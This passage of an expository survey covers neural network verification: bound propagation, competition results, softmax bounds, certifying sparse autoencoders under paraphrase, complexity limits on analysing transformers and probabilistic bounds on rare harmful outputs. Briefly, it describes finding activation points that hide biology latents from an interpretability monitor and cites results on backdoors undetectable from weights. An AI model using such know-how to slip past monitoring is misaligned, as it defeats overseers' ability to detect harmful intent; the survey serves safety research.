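$$\alpha z\le\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}\qquad\text{for any }\alpha\text{ from 0 to 1}.$$

In the example, the upper lines are $(1+x)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. Their $x$ terms cancel when added, leaving an upper bound of 1. Setting $\alpha=1/2$ in both lower lines gives a lower bound of $x/2-x/2=0$, so the method finds the exact range. If $\alpha$ were 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the lower lines would add up to $x$ and the lower bound would fall to −1. Some tools therefore search for the best slopes.

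Even with the best slopes, two lines per neuron may not give a tight bound. On the same range of inputs, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$ rises from 0 to 0.5 and then stays flat. Interval propagation gives an upper bound of 1, and the best bound from linear relaxation is 0.75. Branch-and-bound tightens the bound by splitting the problem and bounding each part separately. If we split the inputs at 0, both neurons are zero on the left half. On the right half, the first neuron equals $x$, and using $\alpha=1$ for the second gives an upper bound of $x-(x-\tfrac12)=0.5$, which is the true maximum. In a larger network, a tool can split the inputs or the states of neurons many times, but each round of splits can double the number of parts.

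### What the tools can verify

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) compares seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The best tools, including the winner, α,β-CROWN, have converged on running linear relaxation on graphics processors and combining it with branch-and-bound. The table shows how many problems α,β-CROWN solved, by proof or counterexample.

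| Task | Parameters | Numbers in the input | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 100% |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Images, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% |
| Images, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% |
| Images, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% |
| Images, VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% |

The collision-avoidance row shows how much the tools have improved. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

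The 100% for VGG-16, by far the largest network in the table, covers only 18 problems, and in some of them only one pixel may change. The task designers also removed the easiest problems from the small-transformer tasks and from the two image tasks listed above VGG-16, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

A proof's reliability also depends on the program that produced it. One set of 50 problems contains hidden counterexamples to every property, so any claimed proof is probably the result of a bug. One tool claimed 12 proofs on this set and another claimed 18. Because of rounding, some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. On the 100-class images, one tool claimed 190 proofs out of 200, and the organisers counted 19 of them as wrong when they allowed for a small rounding error. A longer-term goal of the competition is to require tools to output proofs,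 as research on generating them advances.

### Why attention is harder to bound

The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers with three heads each. Their designers kept them small and replaced layer normalisation to make verification easier. Each pixel's brightness could change by up to 1/255, and α,β-CROWN had 100 seconds to prove that the classification would stay the same. It succeeded for 125 of 200 images. No tool found a counterexample for any of the other 75, so they remained undecided. The designers had already removed most images with known counterexamples.

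Attention makes certification difficult partly because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. If a query and a key both equal $x$, with $x$ between −1 and 1, their product is $x^2$ and lies between 0 and 1, but multiplying the two ranges gives −1 to 1. The head then multiplies its attention weights by values that also depend on the input. Softmax adds another difficulty because it makes every weight depend on every score.

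Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve one part of this problem exactly. Suppose a verifier has found a range for each of $K$ attention scores $s_j$, and needs the minimum of

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}c_j\,\mathrm{softmax}(s)_j,$$

where $c_j$ measures how attention to token $j$ affects the output. This is a weighted average of the $c_j$. Raising one score while holding the others fixed moves the average steadily towards that token's coefficient, so the minimum must occur with every score at one end of its range. That leaves $2^K$ combinations. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that only $K+1$ of them need checking. After sorting the tokens by coefficient, one gives the highest possible scores to the first $m$ tokens and the lowest to the rest, for each $m$ from 0 to $K$.

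For example, suppose three tokens have coefficients 0, 1 and 2, and each $e^{s_j}$ lies between 1 and 2. The four candidates give averages of 1, 0.75, 0.8 and 1, so the exact minimum is 0.75. A cruder method bounds each attention weight separately. Each weight lies between 0.2 and 0.5, which gives a lower bound of only $0.2\times1+0.2\times2=0.6$. The true minimum may be higher than 0.75 if the scores cannot reach their worst values together, but no method that uses only the coefficients and the separate score ranges can prove a higher lower bound.

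Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the method on image classifiers with a single attention block. One classifier distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, using 16 tokens per image. When every pixel could change by up to 0.03, the share of correctly classified images with a proof rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits and a maximum change of 0.02, it rose from 3.3% to 12.9%. They also used pictures of clothing to test a model with an MLP after the attention layer, again with a maximum change of 0.02. The model classified 70.8% of the images correctly, and the method raised the share with a proof from 5.6% to 14.0%.

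None of these models had layer normalisation or a second block, and a language model has dozens of blocks. For large language models, most work on guarantees has moved to other targets. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi list filters around the model, statistical guarantees over a distribution of prompts, and monitors that check an agent's actions while it runs. These methods can be useful, but they don't bound what the network itself computes in the worst case.

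### Verifying a dictionary against the model it explains

Verifying one layer of a language model at a time is more practical than verifying the whole model at once. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use this approach to check whether two kinds of replacement network, sparse autoencoders and transcoders, still match the model when someone rewords the input.

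They took sentences from Wikipedia and chose from each a word with many meanings. They reworded the text before that word in three ways: replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all the content words with synonyms, or having a language model rephrase the sentence. They ran the model on the variants and recorded the activations at the chosen word. The set to be verified is the smallest box containing these activations, with one range for each coordinate.

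They first searched the box for a point where the 20 most active latents differed as much as possible from those on the original sentence. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of latents in both lists by the number in either. If the lists share $s$ latents, this is

$$J=\frac{s}{40-s}.$$

The tests covered nine replacement networks for five openly available models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. After a single word was replaced with a synonym, the overlap averaged across layers ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, or roughly 11 to 18 shared latents. After a full rephrasing, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.54, or roughly 5 to 14 shared latents.

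These results describe the worst points the search found, which may not correspond to any actual sentence. In the study's main example, a prompt asks how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment available online. Ladner and Althoff replaced "someone" with "somebody", built the box, and searched it for a point that would suppress the biology latents. At the point they found, all four of these latents dropped out of the eight most active. This shows that the box contains such a point, but not that changing the word alone would hide the biology latents from someone monitoring the model.

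A stable list of latents would not be enough anyway, because a bad dictionary could show the same harmless latents for every input. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bound the difference between the replacement network and the part of the model it imitates. For a sparse autoencoder at layer $k$, they look for the smallest $\delta$ they can verify such that

$$\|h-\mathrm{SAE}_k(h)\|_\infty\le\delta\quad\text{for every activation }h\text{ in the box}.$$

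The norm is the largest error in any coordinate. A verifier proves an upper bound on this error, and a search for inputs with large errors gives a lower bound.

For a sparse autoencoder on layer 1 of GPT-2, the typical certified error was below 1, which is about how much rewording the input changed the model's own activations. The certified error grew in later layers, but so did the largest errors the search found, so loose bounds cannot be the only cause. Errors were generally larger for transcoders, which have to reproduce an MLP's output rather than their own input.

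### Training a dictionary to be verifiable

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the error set that the verifier computes. This reduced the certified error over the paraphrase boxes by about 90%, but the median was still around 50, and a quarter of the sentences had a certified error above 870. On the original sentences, the average number of active latents fell from 74 to 14, and reconstruction became slightly worse.

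They also tested boxes with the same width in every coordinate, retraining the autoencoder for each size. The table gives the median certified error.

| Largest change per coordinate | Original autoencoder | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Retraining made the bound worse for the smallest box and better for the others. But for both autoencoders, the bound becomes useless while the box is still small. Making the box 50 times wider multiplies the original autoencoder's bound by more than 4,000.

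The same calculations can guarantee that certain latents stay among the top 20. The verifier finds the range of values each latent can take in the box. A latent is certain to stay on the list if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. Even after retraining, this test could guarantee only two or three of the original 20. The true number may be higher, because the test is conservative.

Some of the instability may come from GPT-2 rather than the dictionary, since a faithful dictionary should change when the model's computation does. Ladner and Althoff point out that replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's predicted next token 21% of the time.

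### Why each layer needed its own box

A guarantee for the whole model would require propagating the set of all reworded inputs through every attention block and MLP. Ladner and Althoff found that existing verifiers do not scale to this and often compute intermediate sets too large to support any useful conclusion. They therefore built a new box at each layer from activations they had recorded.

The proof covers every activation in a box, but the connection between the box and the text is based only on a sample of inputs that the researchers ran. A paraphrase outside that sample could produce an activation outside the box, which the proof would not cover.

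Ladner and Althoff propose joining the layers by checking that each block's possible outputs fit inside the box used for the next block, which would give a proof for the whole model. The boxes are currently too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Enlarging a box loosens that layer's bounds and can force later boxes to grow too. Ladner and Althoff suggest that developers could retrain parts of the model to tighten the bounds.

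Large dictionaries are less of an obstacle. The researchers verified an autoencoder for Llama 3.2 1B that has 131,072 latents and keeps only the 32 most active. For fully rephrased sentences, there were typically 131,037 latents that the verifier could neither include in those 32 nor rule out. It still certified upper bounds on the error at layer 1, with a median of about 1.9, roughly ten times the largest error the search found.

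### What counts as the same input, or a harmful output

The collision-avoidance property is easy to write down because distance and speed are already numbers. For images, researchers usually allow each pixel to change slightly and require the classification to stay the same. This is a reasonable substitute for "looks the same to a person", but it excludes many harmless changes, such as moving the whole picture sideways.

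Text is harder, because a small change in an embedding may correspond to no sentence, and two sentences with the same meaning may be far apart. For the sentence classification task in VNN-COMP, the designers generated variants of sentences, converted each to 30 numbers, and drew a box around the results. A property holds if the classifier gives the same answer for every point in the box. The winning tool proved 433 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 647. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence, so it doesn't show that the classifier would fail on an actual sentence. The proofs don't cover rewordings that fall outside the box.

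Specifying the output is even harder. Nobody has a formula for "harmful" that applies to everything a language model might write. A developer could train a second network to recognise harmful text and prove that the second network never flags the first one's output, but the first could still write harmful text that the second fails to recognise.

Another competition task already has this structure. A network generates pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tools verify that the two distances agree. If a picture shows the wrong distance but the second network estimates the requested one, the property can still hold. Someone could at least compare the distance estimates with measurements. Judgments of harm are harder to check, because even careful human judges may disagree, and the answer may depend on who is asking and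 what they do next.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes building AI systems around formal guarantees despite these difficulties. It calls for a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then has to produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. The paper argues that society already requires this of critical infrastructure, and that some AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous if they fail.

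The most basic objection is that the proof applies only to the world model. In one small VNN-COMP task, whose networks contain 275 parameters, the goal is to prove that a controller keeps a drone stable. Another neural network, trained to approximate the physics, represents the drone's motion. The winning tool proved 68 of the 80 properties and found counterexamples to the other 12. If a real drone moved differently from the approximation, those 68 proofs would be little evidence that the controller keeps it stable.

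Engineers who favour formal methods can reply that every safety calculation for a bridge or an aircraft also depends on a model, which engineers test against measurements and use with a margin for error. On this view, a proof rules out mistakes in one part of the argument and makes the remaining assumptions explicit. The reply is good for a drone, whose motion people can measure, but much weaker for a system that advises millions of people, because the world model would have to predict what those people do with the advice.

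A second objection is that verification does not scale to the systems that cause the most concern, and current tools do leave many problems undecided even for transformers with under 80,000 parameters. But a safety guarantee need not cover the whole AI system. A large unverified model could design a small controller, and a verifier could check the controller before anyone uses it. The 13,000-parameter collision-avoidance networks are already small enough to verify this way.

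This arrangement also makes the specification easier, because "never turns towards a nearby aircraft" is much more precise than "causes no harm". The arrangement helps only if the large model can act solely through outputs that someone can verify. A chatbot's ordinary replies do not meet that condition, because they affect the world through whoever reads them.

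## Deciding in general what a transformer can output

The competition's verifiers sometimes stopped without an answer. A better verifier would solve more of those problems, but could any program solve all of them? In complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, this is a decision problem, meaning a yes-or-no question about every member of a class. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines one of the simplest such questions: given a transformer $T$ that accepts or rejects texts, is there any text $w$ that it accepts, written $T(w)=1$?

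Many verification tasks require deciding whether a transformer accepts any input of a certain kind. For example, to check that a transformer accepts only messages in which every key has a value next to it, we check whether it accepts any message with a key that lacks one. For a language model, "accepts" could mean that a certain token is the most likely next token.

### Degrees of difficulty

A problem is decidable if a single program answers every instance correctly and always finishes. The halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program ever stops, is undecidable.

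Decidable problems can still take far too long to solve. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Can a prompt of at most 1,000 tokens make this model output that token?" is in NP, because a prompt that works is a certificate that one forward pass can check. No short certificate for a "no" is known in general, so the question can remain open after a thousand failed attacks, although one successful attack would settle it.

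NEXPTIME allows exponentially more time and exponentially longer certificates than NP. EXPSPACE allows an exponential amount of memory and sets no separate limit on time. A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-complete problem, and it has been proved that none solves a problem that is complete for NEXPTIME or EXPSPACE.

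### What Rice's theorem covers

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a general undecidability result. Let $\mathcal P$ be a set of partial computable functions, meaning functions that some program computes, possibly running forever on some inputs. If $\mathcal P$ contains at least one such function but not all of them, then no program can decide, given the code of an arbitrary program, whether the function that code computes is in $\mathcal P$.

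The proof turns any such decider into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose the function that never returns anything is outside $\mathcal P$, and $f$ is inside. Given a program $M$, write a new program that first runs $M$ and then computes $f$. The new program's function is in $\mathcal P$ exactly if $M$ halts. (If the function that never returns anything is inside $\mathcal P$, the same argument works for the functions outside it.)

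Rice's theorem rules out a method that decides, for every program, whether what it computes has a property such as "never outputs dangerous instructions". It does not rule out proving such a property of a particular program, so it does not show that language models cannot be analysed, as people sometimes conclude. Engineers have proved a C compiler and an operating-system kernel correct, although the theorem covers the languages they wrote them in.

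The theorem also requires programs with unlimited memory. A model with finite precision and a fixed context window has finitely many inputs, and every forward pass finishes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 positions, running all $10^{5000}$ full-length prompts and the shorter ones would answer any question about the next token. Questions about longer outputs are also decidable if the model always picks the most likely token and sees only the last 1,000, because the contents of its window must repeat within about $10^{5000}$ steps, and from then on the output cycles. In both cases, the check would take far too long to finish in practice.

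Rice's theorem applies to some idealised classes of transformer. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can carry out any computation if there is no limit on the length of their chain of thought, the intermediate steps they write out. Earlier proofs needed hardmax attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring positions. The new proof simulates a machine with a few counters. Each token in the chain records one step of the machine, and attention recovers a counter's value by comparing how many tokens record an increase with how many record a decrease.

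The proof assumes attention scores scaled by the logarithm of the text's length and neurons whose output can jump from 0 to 1. For arbitrary inputs, it also needs information about the relative positions of tokens, without which the construction can't even recognise palindromes. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues study what these transformers can compute, but undecidability follows directly, because a program that could tell whether any given transformer of this kind ever accepts would solve the halting problem. This undecidability result doesn't apply to a deployed model, because its chain of thought has a maximum length.

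### From logic puzzles to ReLU networks

Hardness proofs work by reduction, which means translating every instance of a problem already known to be hard into an instance of the new one. In their work on collision avoidance, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, using a reduction from a logic puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or not B or C".

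A simple version of the reduction gives each variable an input between 0 and 1. The clause above becomes

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-c),$$

which is 0 when $a=0$, $b=1$ and $c=0$, the only choice that violates the clause, and 1 for every other choice of zeros and ones. An input of 1/2 could cheat, so the network also adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)+\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12-x)$ for each variable, which reaches its maximum of 1/2 only at 0 and 1. With $m$ clauses and $n$ variables, the output can reach $m+n/2$ only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that always found the maximum quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

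### From equations to attention

Attention makes the general problem undecidable. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that no program can decide, for every softmax transformer with just two attention layers, whether it accepts any text at all. This holds even for transformers without masking or position information, which can't tell the order of their tokens. The proof relies on the answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, which is that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

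To see how a transformer can check such an equation, take $x^2-2y^2=1$. A text represents a guess at a solution, where $x$ is the number of a's in the text and $y$ is the number of b's. The total number of tokens, including an end marker, is $N$.

In the first layer, every score is zero, so softmax gives each token a weight of $1/N$ and the head computes averages. Every position now holds the fractions $x/N$ and $y/N$, along with $1/N$ for the end marker. A ReLU network then keeps $x/N$ only at the a's, $y/N$ only at the b's and $1/N$ only at the end marker. Averaging again in the second layer gives

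$$\frac{x^2}{N^2},\qquad\frac{y^2}{N^2},\qquad\frac1{N^2}.$$

The transformer accepts if

$$\frac1{N^2}-\left|\frac{x^2}{N^2}-\frac{2y^2}{N^2}-\frac1{N^2}\right|>0.$$

All the terms are multiples of $1/N^2$, so this holds only if the equation holds exactly. The text "aaabb" has $x=3$, $y=2$ and $N=6$. Since $9-8=1$, the left-hand side is 1/36, and the transformer accepts. For "aab" the left-hand side is 0, and the transformer rejects. Equations of higher degree need extra kinds of token to hold intermediate products, so $x^3$ becomes $t\cdot x$ with the added condition $t=x^2$. A general method for deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text would therefore also decide whether any given equation has a solution.

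This argument requires exact arithmetic and no limit on text length. In the common 16-bit number format, the smallest positive number is $2^{-24}$, which equals $1/N^2$ when $N$ is 4,096. For much longer texts, the quantity that separates acceptance from rejection rounds to zero.

### What finite precision and bounded length change

The work by Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange shows how much depends on such assumptions. They study encoders, which read a whole text at once, and prove their hardness results for hardmax attention by reduction from tiling puzzles.

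| Restriction on the encoder | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic, any length | Undecidable |
| Number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| Length at most $n$, with $n$ written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Length at most $n$, with $n$ written in unary | NP-complete |
| Fixed number of bits, any encoding of position | Decidable but NEXPTIME-hard |
| Fixed number of bits, periodic encoding of position | In NEXPTIME |

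The two rows for bounded length describe the same search and differ only in how they measure the size of the problem. A limit of a million tokens takes 20 digits to write in binary and a million marks in unary, so the search looks exponentially harder when measured against the binary length. A commercial model's context window is much shorter than its list of weights, so the unary row fits such a model more closely.

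An attention head that computes with a fixed number of bits can distinguish only a limited number of cases. So if the encoder accepts a very long text, it also accepts a shorter version with pieces cut out, whose length is at most exponential in the size of the encoder. A search for an accepted text can therefore stop at that length.

Fixed precision doesn't always keep the shortest accepted text that short. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study transformers in which each head attends to exactly one position and a mask can restrict it to earlier ones. In their introductory example, a transformer accepts only texts of the form

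$$0000a_1\#\,0001a_2\#\,0010a_3\#\cdots1111a_{16}\#,$$

where each $a_i$ is a letter and only certain letters may follow one another. At each # sign, a head looks back to the previous # and checks that the four-digit number has gone up by one. The shortest accepted text has 96 symbols. Each further digit adds only a little to the transformer but doubles the number of blocks.

To reach EXPSPACE, the construction stacks many such sequences as rows. A head finds the block directly above by attending to the most recent block with the same number, so the transformer can enforce rules between rows as well as within them. If each row records the memory of a computer with $2^n$ cells, these rules can require each row to follow from the previous one by one legal step. When that computer only counts as high as its memory allows, the shortest accepted text has at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols, which is about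 $10^{308}$ for $n=10$.

Deciding whether such a transformer accepts anything is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same texts. The result depends on small design details. If every head looks only at earlier positions and breaks ties by taking the first candidate instead of the most recent, the complexity of deciding whether the transformer accepts anything drops to NEXPTIME.

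### Finding circuits

Finding an explanation is a different search problem. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses such searches for MLPs, treating each neuron as a unit. A typical task is to find a sufficient circuit of limited size, which is a small set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is removed.

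Many versions of this query are NP-hard even when the circuit only has to match the network on one known input. They remain hard for shallow networks. Queries about all possible inputs can be harder still, because answering them means deciding whether a single circuit gives the right output on every input. This difference helps explain why a circuit can match a network on the tested inputs and fail on others.

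Many of the hard queries are also hard to approximate. No efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons, or a chosen percentage, of the smallest one, even if it is allowed to give occasional wrong answers or run slowly at times. These results assume that the standard conjectures of complexity theory are true. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* presents a similar result to cognitive scientists who hope that full access to an artificial network offers a shortcut to understanding it.

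Some more modest queries are tractable. A *quasi-minimal* circuit is sufficient for the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to the circuit, but it may contain others it doesn't need. For a single input, one can find such a circuit by putting the neurons in any order and testing the network with progressively more of them removed in that order. The full network works and the empty one fails, so at some point removing one more neuron breaks the circuit. A binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. This shows that the behaviour of the circuit depends on a particular neuron, though the circuit may be far from the smallest, and a different order may give a different circuit.

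### What this implies for one trained model

None of these theorems shows that any particular trained transformer is hard to analyse. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows over an infinite family of problems, and the hard cases are networks built to encode puzzles, equations or enormous counters. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, but current tools solve all the standard collision-avoidance problems. The EXPSPACE result depends on texts too long for any context window.

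It is an open question whether training produces anything like the hard cases. Transformers easily learn to tell whether a text has more a's than b's but have trouble learning whether the number of a's is even, so some simple functions that a transformer can represent are hard to learn. But Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues found that transformers readily learn comparisons that involve powers of counts, such as whether the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's. The undecidability proof uses the same kind of arithmetic. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether transformers can learn very compact solutions.

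Besides worst-case hardness, there is another theoretical obstacle. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks have behaviour that no efficient inspection of their weights can reveal.

The theorems rule out a fully automatic method that always gives an answer and is never wrong, for every transformer in these classes. Progress is still possible if any of these requirements is dropped. For example, the verifiers in the competition may answer "unknown", and ARC's estimators may be wrong.

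### Restricted programs and automata

Another option is to work with a narrower class of models that is easier to analyse. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) does this with C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. A C-RASP program can check whether brackets are balanced by counting the opening and closing ones up to each position. It accepts the input if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the two totals are equal at the end.

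Jiang, Hague and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software that has highly optimised checkers. A checker can then try to prove that two programs accept the same texts, whatever the length of the text. The problem is undecidable in general, so the checker won't always succeed, but learning a program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds on the researchers' benchmarks.

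The proofs are about the program, and nobody has a way to turn an ordinary trained transformer into such a program. A program learned from a transformer's answers would be another replacement model, and someone would have to show that it matches the original on texts it wasn't learned from. C-RASP may also be too limited. It can compare only sums of counts, and the experiments with powers of counts suggest that transformers learn more than C-RASP can express. This would contradict the conjecture that C-RASP captures everything transformers can learn from short texts and apply to longer ones.

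Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, start from a transformer instead. A weighted automaton has a fixed number of states and one matrix $M_\sigma$ for each token $\sigma$. It assigns a text the number

$$f(\sigma_1\cdots\sigma_n)=\nu\,M_{\sigma_1}\cdots M_{\sigma_n}\,\tau,$$

where $\nu$ is a row vector and $\tau$ a column vector. Unlike transformers, automata of this kind come with well-understood algorithms for comparing and simplifying them.

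The method covers a decoder with a single attention layer. It first rewrites attention as a recurrent calculation, updating a running total after each token. This works for one query at a time, but the query comes from the last token, which isn't available to a network processing tokens from left to right until the end. The claimed equivalence with an RNN is therefore weaker than it sounds, although the next step needs only the model's outputs, which could come directly from the transformer.

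That step builds a table with a row for every possible beginning $p$, a column for every possible ending $s$, and the model's output on the combined text $ps$ in each cell. The rank of the full infinite table is the smallest number of states an automaton needs to compute the model's outputs exactly. In practice, Agarwal and colleagues limit beginnings and endings to a maximum length $\theta$ and approximate the table with singular value decomposition.

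With a vocabulary of 100,000 and $\theta=2$, there are about $10^{10}$ beginnings and as many endings, so filling the table takes about $10^{20}$ runs of the model. The guarantee for the resulting automaton covers only texts of up to $\theta$ tokens, and the table already contains the model's output on all of them. The guarantee would extend to longer texts if the model behaved exactly like a small automaton, but nobody has shown that a trained transformer does. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that for some transformers in the class they study, even the smallest equivalent finite automaton is doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. Agarwal and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real transformer. They suggest randomised algorithms that would avoid building the full table, but an automaton estimated from a sample of texts would have at best a statistical guarantee.

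## Bounding rare outputs of a language model by running it

A developer who can't prove anything about a large model can still run it and count its failures. This works for a network of any size and requires no knowledge of its internals, but it works poorly for rare behaviour. A popular service may answer a billion prompts, so a failure that occurs once in a million responses matters, but an ordinary test will probably miss it. Researchers have tried to get more information from each forward pass by using the probabilities of tokens the model did not output or by studying its activations on runs that didn't fail.

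### What a clean sample guarantees

The standard way to turn a count of failures into a bound is the Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934. Suppose $x$ of $n$ independent runs fail. The upper limit is the failure rate $\bar p$ at which a result this good would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom nk\,\bar p^{\,k}(1-\bar p)^{n-k}=0.05.$$

If no run fails, only the first term remains, which gives the rough $3/n$ rule for clean samples:

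$$(1-\bar p)^n=0.05,\qquad \bar p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A million clean runs are therefore compatible with about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. One failure in the million runs would raise the limit from about 3 in a million to about 4.7 in a million. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion clean runs.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version of the bound, which allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. After a million runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3.7 in a million. The lower limit is zero, so a sample without failures can't show that a failure is possible.

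The 95% means that, whatever the true failure rate, at most one test in twenty will give an upper limit below it. The limit applies to future inputs only if they come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Suppose a model always fails on a certain kind of prompt, which makes up one in ten million of the prompts in the test distribution. A million runs would have about a 90% chance of including no such prompts. If users then discover this kind of prompt and it grows to 1% of traffic, the model will fail on 1% of prompts, over 3,000 times the upper limit.

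### Following the possible responses to one prompt

Random sampling can give many different responses to the same prompt, and it ignores the probabilities of the tokens it doesn't draw. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that also uses those probabilities.

BEAVER treats the possible responses as a tree. Each branch adds a token, and the probability of a partial response is the product of the token probabilities along its path. An *oracle*, which is any fixed program that accepts or rejects a complete response, defines what is forbidden. At any point in the search, some responses are known to be forbidden, others are known to be allowed, and the rest are unresolved. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of response $s$, then

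$$\sum_{s\ \text{known forbidden}}\mu(s)\ \le\ P(\text{forbidden})\ \le\ 1-\sum_{s\ \text{known allowed}}\mu(s).$$

The difference between the two bounds is the total unresolved probability. Both bounds are sound after every step, so the user can stop the program at any time.

Take a model with two tokens, A and B, whose responses are always two tokens long. The only forbidden response is BB.

| Forward passes | New information | Bounds on the probability of BB |
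|---|---|---|
| 1 | A has probability 0.9, B has 0.1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | AA has probability 0.72, AB has 0.18 | 0 to 0.10 |
| 3 | BA has probability 0.07, BB has 0.03 | exactly 0.03 |

BEAVER always expands the most likely unresolved branch, so it expands A on its second pass. If it had expanded B instead, the bounds after two passes would have been 0.03 and 0.93.

A real model may have 150,000 possible tokens at each step, so the program stops when every unresolved branch has a probability below some tolerance $\varepsilon$. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of expansion reaches this point in fewer forward passes. Adding a token can't make a partial response more likely, so the branches leading to any branch above the tolerance are also above it. Any method has to expand all the branches above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those. BEAVER's expansion rule isn't the best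 for every purpose, though. In one test, another rule showed that 73 prompts were safe, compared with BEAVER's 54, although it used 30% more forward passes.

### Tests on models of up to 70 billion parameters

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five openly available models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to complete email addresses from a public archive, continue C or C++ code, and finish sentences likely to provoke toxic text. The researchers used 300 prompts for each task, with instructions designed to elicit the forbidden behaviour, and limited responses to 16 or 32 tokens. A prompt counted as risky if the probability of a forbidden response was above 10%, and as safe otherwise.

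The researchers compared BEAVER with a verifier that samples whole responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the different ones it has seen. This verifier's bounds are also sound, but each sample requires generating a full response, and repeated responses don't tighten the bounds. On the toxicity task, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky with less than a quarter of the forward passes. For Llama 3.3 70B, it proved 279 of the 300 prompts risky, while the sampling verifier proved 34. On code, BEAVER proved only 1.2 times as many prompts risky. The two methods did about equally well on email addresses, although sampling took 13 times as many passes.

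BEAVER is better at proving that a bad response is common than that it is rare. To save memory, it discards the least likely tokens and counts their probability as unresolved. On the code and toxicity tasks, the discarded probability averaged about 2% per prompt, so the upper bound usually couldn't fall much below 2%. Lowering the tolerance helps only slowly. For one model on the code task, reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowered the average unresolved probability from 39% to 15% but took 28 times as many forward passes.

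Responses that can be worded in many ways are especially hard to resolve. The researchers also tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer, sampling the reasoning and then using BEAVER to bound the answers that could follow it. When one model's reasoning ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request, BEAVER could prove the answer safe in only 1 of 301 cases, because each wording of a refusal was too unlikely for the program to follow. Longer responses make the problem worse, and an ordinary chat reply is much longer than 32 tokens.

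The proofs also assume that the probabilities the model returns are exact. Wadhwa and colleagues found small differences between two sets of results for the same prompts, and they attribute these differences partly to variation in the probabilities their server returned.

### Proving that a rare response is possible

Nazeri and colleagues look for much rarer responses and give only a lower bound on their probability. They assume that text the oracle labels harmful stays harmful whatever follows it. Once the oracle labels a partial response harmful, they can add its full probability to the bound and stop searching that branch.

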